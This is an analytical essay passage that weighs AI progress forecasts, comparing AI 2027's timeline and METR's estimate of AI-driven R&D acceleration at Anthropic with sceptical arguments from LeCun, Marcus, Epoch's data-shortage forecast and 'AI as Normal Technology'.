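*AI 2027* describes faster progress than its team's median forecasts, though its title has led many readers to treat 2027 as the central estimate. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander explains that Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The other team members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning there is about a 20% chance that events move at least that fast.

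The most likely year can come well before the median year. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of arrival at 8% for 2026, 16% for 2027, 13% for 2028, 10% for 2029 and 8% for 2030, and spreads the remaining 45% over later years. The most likely single year is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is 24%, and the median falls in 2030. Lifland's median for a superhuman programmer was also 2030. AI 2027 did not include a note about this until November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

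If 2027 passes without a superhuman programmer, that will not refute the probabilities given in AI 2027, though people who took the story as its central forecast will feel that it does. AI 2027 is partly responsible for that impression, because the year is in its title.

AI 2027 dates its events by month, which can also make the forecast seem more precise than it is. During 2027, OpenBrain's systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. AI 2027 describes this pace as roughly a median guess but considers it plausible that the change could happen up to about five times slower or faster, so the twelve months could be anything from ten weeks to five years. The scenario dates the theft of Agent-2's weights by Chinese spies to February 2027 because it needs some date for the event. Specific months help readers notice how events might interact and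 let anyone compare the forecast with what has happened by each date, but they don't make it more accurate.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November 2026, was the first public outside measurement of something close to the progress multiplier. METR had access to the company from 12 August to 29 October. Its staff studied training compute, benchmark scores of unreleased models and the company's own forecasts. They also held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens.

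The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR's staff would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

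METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute kept growing, but no faster than before. This weakens one of the rival explanations Todd considered earlier in the year in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Claude Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessors, so he thought Anthropic might have trained a much larger model and simply brought future gains forward.

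METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people and only a little through fully autonomous work, although there were signs that this would soon change.

The result is sensitive to the choice of models and method. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October. They come at the end of the series, where each point strongly affects the slope. Without the newest data, Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model had given a figure of 1.7. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 with other methods, and that including models from all developers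 reduced the estimate to 1.4.

METR offers two explanations for that last figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The public ECI followed a straight line through September, which gives some support to a smaller industry-wide acceleration. However, the public ECI doesn't include the unreleased models.

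Outsiders can't check the most important part of the argument. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks. His reason is serious, but without the redacted evidence, the 80% is an expert opinion that nobody else can test. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

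There is some reason to trust that judgement, because the people who reached it had expected otherwise and so are less likely to have found only what they were looking for. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Comparing the study with the scenario

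Mowshowitz reads a twofold speed-up as several months ahead of AI 2027. But the scenario's multiplier covers only algorithmic progress and counts only AI's contribution, while METR's covers all progress from every cause. To convert between them, one can use the scenario's assumption that algorithms account for half of progress, hold compute growth constant, and credit AI with 80% of the acceleration.

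| METR's figure for overall progress | Pace if only AI's share of the acceleration counts | Implied multiplier for algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.5 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.4 |
| 3.0 | 2.60 | 4.2 |

The middle row supports Mowshowitz, since OpenBrain's multiplier in the scenario reaches 2 at the end of 2026 and 3 in January 2027. But the first row matches the scenario's multiplier for early 2026, and the last row exceeds its multiplier for March 2027. METR's range is therefore consistent with a company most of a year behind the scenario or five months ahead of it.

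The conversion could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic's researchers already used AI before October 2025, so comparing with that period understates AI's effect. But the index consists of tasks that software or a language model can grade, where RL has helped most. If progress on other work has accelerated less, the true multiplier is lower. The data also come from one company, while OpenBrain represents whichever company is leading.

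These uncertainties also matter for policy. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that Anthropic has set a threshold of two years' progress in one year, by which point it plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. These estimates are too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

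METR found no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding changed several times during the study. Even if the conclusion is right, a year of faster progress at a company that kept adding chips and staff doesn't show that the feedback loop can sustain itself.

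### Faster workers and faster progress

Some people quote numbers far larger than 2. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because one person becoming more productive is not the same as the whole company speeding up.

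A calculation illustrates the second reason. Suppose programming takes up 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it 12 times faster. A week of work now takes 0.6 + 0.4/12, or 0.63 weeks, so the researcher gets about 1.6 times as much done. The company gains even less if the extra ideas have to wait for the same GPUs. AI 2027 does not equate faster programming with equally faster research, since its enormous workforce of programmers speeds up algorithmic progress only fourfold.

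People also misjudge their own speed. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025, in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on software they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The developers expected AI to save 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but they took 19% longer with it.

The 19% result, which some sceptics still cite as a fact about AI, comes from a study of early-2025 tools and no longer describes current models. METR reported in February 2026 that newer tools appear to speed developers up, but that it could no longer trust its method. Some developers declined to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study, so the real gain was probably larger than the raw data showed.

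Other estimates fall between the trial and the Slack polls. In METR's survey of technical workers in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written before Mythos was announced, put the speed-up in research engineering at 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic a few months later.

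Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, fitted several standard economic models to this figure, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This result is less objective than a count of code can make it look, because Kwa assumed that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it used to be. AI-written code may well be longer, and some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

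These estimates make some speed-up very likely, but they can't show whether a company is progressing 1.3 times as fast or three times as fast. Benchmark scores over time are better evidence of the size of the speed-up, even though they are biased towards tasks that software can grade.

### Two rejected papers

Research itself is harder to grade, but one small experiment tested it directly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the original papers then judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

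Agents that can do the engineering but not produce a paper that experts accept fit the AI 2027 scenario fairly well, though a sceptic might take them as a refutation. Agent-2 has roughly the same imbalance in January 2027. It nearly equals the best experts at designing and running experiments, but its "research taste", its sense of what to study and which experiments are worth running, only matches the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists. According to AI 2027, taste is difficult to train because feedback takes longer and there is less data.

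The experiment also fits METR's finding that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people. A model can help someone who has already chosen a question without judging which questions matter. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and Anthropic's unreleased models are stronger than the ones in this test. Repeating the experiment on several dozen questions with each new generation of models, and with judges who don't know which papers came from an AI, would show whether research taste is improving as fast as engineering.

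The scenario is most likely to be proved wrong on this point in the coming months. Between March and mid-2027, OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 4 to 10. Better programming alone can't explain that rise, because Agent-3 has already automated programming, so judgement has to improve quickly too. If companies' models keep writing excellent code through 2027 while people still choose the experiments and reject the papers, the multiplier should level off well below 10.

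AI 2027 does well on SOURCE, because it describes the training that would produce each model, and on EXPOSURE, because it gives dates for its multipliers. It is weak on DEPENDENCE, because the arrival of a superhuman programmer in 2027 relies on each doubling of the time horizon taking less time than the last, and the leap that follows relies on models learning to grade work that has no checkable answer.

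## Forecasts that progress would stall

People who expected AI progress to slow or stop have also based forecasts on how developers train models. Some of their arguments were more precise than the classic case for an intelligence explosion, but several still turned out wrong.

### Errors that compound

Language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time and condition each token on those before it. In 2023 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that this design could not produce long correct answers. If each step has a probability e of a mistake that ruins the answer, and the mistakes are independent, the probability of getting n steps right is (1 − e)^n. With a 1% error rate, a model gets through 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time.

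On this view, better training has limited benefit, because halving the error rate only doubles the length of answer a model can manage. In posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepted that training on human preferences might lower the error rate. But he thought the chance of a correct answer would still fall exponentially with length until developers gave up token-by-token generation.

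In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, adds that the error rate is assumed to stay constant and that the model is assumed never to recover from a mistake. Miranda proposes comparing the formula with one that allows recovery. If a model with error rate e has a probability q of getting back on track at each step after a mistake, its chance of being on track settles at q/(q + e) instead of falling to zero. The table uses an error rate of 1% and invented recovery rates.

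| Steps | On track if errors are permanent | If q = 1% | If q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50% | 91% |

Even a poor ability to recover from mistakes changes the result completely. But Miranda reports no measurements of q for real models, and recovery helps only when a mistake can be undone. An agent that has deleted the only copy of a file can't get it back by noticing the error.

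Some mistakes also matter more than others. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite a measurement that only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context. If only those tokens could ruin a 1,000-token answer, a 1% error rate on each would leave a 40% chance of success. The team built this model from other people's findings and did not fit it to data.

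### The training change that allowed repair

In a discussion reproduced in *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a commenter called Razied defended a better version of LeCun's argument, limited to systems trained purely by imitation. A model trained on human text has seen few examples of someone making its kind of mistake and then correcting it. In a chess commentary, it might write that the queen was captured when it wasn't, and then continue as if this were true. Razied thought that teaching it to recover would take a dataset of corrected mistakes many times larger than the internet, and that such a dataset was unlikely ever to exist.

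The essayist Gwern replied that models could already write down a wrong answer, reconsider it and correct it. The probability of error could therefore fall during an answer as well as rise. But models trained mostly by imitation corrected themselves unreliably.

Reinforcement learning removed the need for Razied's impossible dataset, because nobody has to write corrections for the model to learn from. The model generates its own attempts, including some with mistakes. If it makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, a simple grader gives that attempt the same score as one without mistakes, and training makes both kinds of attempt more likely.

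Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how a model's earlier mistakes affect its later ones. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number, and asked them to look up one word per turn and keep a running total. Then they replaced some of the models' earlier totals with wrong ones. Models that answered directly made more new mistakes when more of the earlier totals were wrong, and larger models were no more resistant. LeCun's formula was too optimistic for these models, because earlier errors made later ones more likely.

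Qwen3 models trained with RL to think before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier total was wrong. The team suggests that RL may have made them aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in the earlier text. It may also have helped that the software removed their earlier reasoning, and that they didn't refer back to their old totals. Because the models ignored earlier mistakes rather than repairing them, the experiment is better evidence against the assumption that errors are independent than against the assumption that they are permanent.

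In a separate test, the models had to add up many numbers in one turn. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result implies about one fatal error per 10,000 steps. Addition is much simpler than real work, and a model can split it into parts, so these numbers don't apply to other tasks.

The formula can even support optimism. If step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time roughly doubles with each gain, from 69 steps to 138 and then 277. Someone who tracked only accuracy would see diminishing returns, because the second gain is half the size of the first.

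In the 2024 interview, LeCun also thought that a language model couldn't use more computation on harder questions, because it uses a fixed amount for each token. He expected systems that could do this within a few years, but with a design extremely different from that of autoregressive models. OpenAI released its first reasoning models six months later. They were still autoregressive, and they used more computation on hard problems by writing more tokens.

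### What LeCun holds now

LeCun still used the phrase "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. In 2026 he based his case mainly on the physical world. Brown University (2026) quotes him as calling the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". His new company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build world models, which learn to predict the consequences of actions from video and other sensory data.

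He accepts that language models are good at programming and mathematics. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that, speaking in Seoul in October, he contrasted this with the lack of fully self-driving cars, even though a teenager can learn to drive in hours. His explanation, in Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, is that reasoning in those two fields consists mostly of manipulating symbols. This may be right, but it undercuts much of the compounding argument. One wrong step can make a proof or a program fail, so compounding errors should have done the most damage in these fields.

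LeCun's newer argument compares the amount of data in text with the amount a child takes in through sight. In IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, he puts nearly all public text on the internet at 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or about 100 terabytes. A four-year-old's optic nerve has carried about the same amount, at 2 megabytes a second over some 16,000 waking hours. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. He was already making this comparison in 2024, before the models improved.

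Raw bytes are a poor measure of what can be learned, since successive moments of vision are nearly identical. People blind from birth also reach normal intelligence, though LeCun could answer that touch carries a similar amount of data. More importantly, developers now train frontier models with images and reinforcement learning as well as text, so even if the conclusion is true, it is weak evidence about what current methods can reach.

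Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, reports that LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study in October 2026 claiming that a small model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. To support a forecast that language models will stall, LeCun would also need to show that the smaller model's advantage leads to better work, and that training the larger model further doesn't remove that advantage.

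### The wall of 2022

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) that predicting words is not the same as understanding, and that scaling laws are observed patterns that might stop holding. He wrote that larger models had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, so scaling might already be near diminishing returns. He wanted hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

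Marcus was right that loss and ability are different things. Performance on most of the tasks that Lourie, Hu and Cho later examined did not improve predictably as loss fell. He was also right that Geoffrey Hinton had been overconfident in 2016, when Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. By Marcus's account, deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist by 2022.

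His doubts about reasoning held up less well. His strongest example was a 2021 contest at NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, where a program built on symbolic rules beat the best neural network three to one. He took this as a sign that deep learning struggles with novelty. Four and a half years later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which differ from NetHack but test much the same weakness.

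The progress that contradicted Marcus's forecast came from chains of thought and RL with automatic graders. Marcus can fairly say that enlarging GPT-3 would not have been enough, and that models that run code and use proof-checking software are a kind of hybrid. But a neural network trained with RL is still deep learning, which was the subject of his essay's title.

In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. That description is fair, but the essay also suggested that the limit might be close. Progress since 2022 is strong evidence against a nearby limit, but it leaves open whether scaling can lead to AGI. If readers remember only the claim about AGI, no improvement short of AGI can count against the essay.

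### Running out of text

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI made the best-known forecast of a data shortage. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), they compared the growth of training sets with the stock of human text and estimated that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. A 2024 revision put the stock of public text at around 300 trillion tokens and moved the date to between 2026 and 2032. By then, researchers knew that carefully filtered web pages worked well and that models could learn from the same text several times.

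LeCun's figure for the stock of public text is about a tenth as large. If compute grows fivefold a year and developers divide it evenly between model size and data, training sets grow about 2.2-fold a year. A tenfold disagreement about the stock therefore moves the date by less than three years, so this forecast is more robust than it may look.

A shortage of text would also slow pretraining gradually. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a developer limited to 10 trillion tokens could not get the reducible loss below 0.036, however large the network, compared with 0.157 for Chinchilla itself. With 300 trillion tokens, the limit falls to 0.010. These figures are calculated as if every token were new and equally useful, which isn't true of real text.

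Villalobos and colleagues were right that human text is finite and that developers would need other sources of training data. Their estimates assumed that existing training trends would continue, and they did not claim that AI progress would end when the text ran out. Readers who drew that conclusion overlooked synthetic data and RL, although neither fully replaces human text.

### A smooth line that could not bend

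El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, used the scaling laws to dispute AI 2027 and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. He argued that loss had fallen smoothly as compute grew more than a millionfold, with no sign of AI improving itself, and that this refuted the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion.

The main chart could not have shown such a sign. El Louadi calculated its "observed" loss from the growth of training compute, using the Kaplan team's power law, rather than plotting the measured losses of successive models. The calculation has no input for better methods, so the line would have looked the same if AI had doubled the pace of research.

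Real measurements of loss against compute would have a similar problem. Self-acceleration is about how quickly a company finds better methods, so researchers have to look for it over time at a known level of spending.

A second chart shows annual research spending rising from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while the yearly gain on MMLU fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. Leading models were close to the top of MMLU by 2025, and a model that scores 90% can't gain another 16 points. Treating smaller gains near a benchmark's maximum as a stall is the same mistake as treating a steep rise in its scores as a sudden leap.

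El Louadi was right that nobody had observed a self-sustaining loop, and nobody has yet. But METR later estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast, mostly because of AI. This is evidence against inferring from smooth curves that there is no acceleration at all. The estimate is uncertain, but it is a measurement that could have come out differently.

### A limit outside training

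A stronger sceptical position holds even if training doesn't stall. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products and getting people to adopt them, each of which can take years or decades. Factories were slow to benefit from electric motors because owners had to reorganise their buildings and production to suit them. In medicine and other risky fields, developers also have to find out how a system performs in real use. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis did much worse in hospitals than its developer had reported.

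New benchmark records hardly affect this argument, because someone could accept every result on FrontierMath and still expect hospitals, courts and factories to change slowly. The argument implies a slow takeoff by Christiano's economic measure but has much less bearing on takeoff speed by Bostrom's.

In a November 2025 article in the magazine Asterisk, written with members of the AI 2027 team, the two authors agreed that most existing benchmarks would probably saturate soon. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. Their forecast therefore needs a reason other than slow adoption in hospitals to expect that strong AGI is not close.

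Adoption is also a weak barrier inside AI companies, which don't need a regulator's approval or a redesigned factory to use a new model in their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies better to the next stage, when the AI systems are supposed to cure diseases or run an economy. That work requires knowledge that comes only from trials and use, and more automated programmers won't shorten a two-year clinical trial to a week.

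### How far experts underestimated benchmarks

Experts as a group have also underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from AI experts and successful forecasters, asked its panel about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult programming problems. The median forecast was 14%, and models reached 33%. The two figures refer to different sets of problems, so a difference in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

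A score more than twice as high as forecast can reflect only a small error about the pace of AI. Nobody has published a slope for this comparison, but if it were 0.4 in the ECI's formula, going from 14% to 33% would take only 2.8 points of capability, or less than three months of progress at the recent rate. With a slope of 0.2, it would take nearly five months. The result is a good reason to expect faster benchmark progress than such panels predict, but a much weaker reason to bring forward their dates for AGI.

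### Grounded and wrong

LeCun's compounding-error argument met most of the requirements for a grounded forecast. He based it on a specific training signal, imitation of human text, and gave a formula whose inputs researchers could measure. The argument was wrong because he treated a limit of one training recipe as a limit of autoregressive models in general. People who predicted that a shortage of text would end progress made the same error about machine learning as a whole. In both cases, developers changed the recipe within a few years.

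Moving the threshold after a system has met it is a separate error, which makes a forecast impossible to disprove. Sceptics can avoid it by writing down in advance which task they expect models to still fail, on what date and with which methods. They may change their minds later about what matters, but should then count the original forecast as wrong.

LeCun's argument passes SOURCE but fails DEPENDENCE, because its conclusion no longer held when the training method changed. Marcus's essay is weakest on EXPOSURE, because it gave no date or score by which readers could judge its claim that deep learning was hitting a wall. *AI as Normal Technology* does well on DEPENDENCE as a forecast of slow adoption, because most of its reasons would still hold under a new training method.
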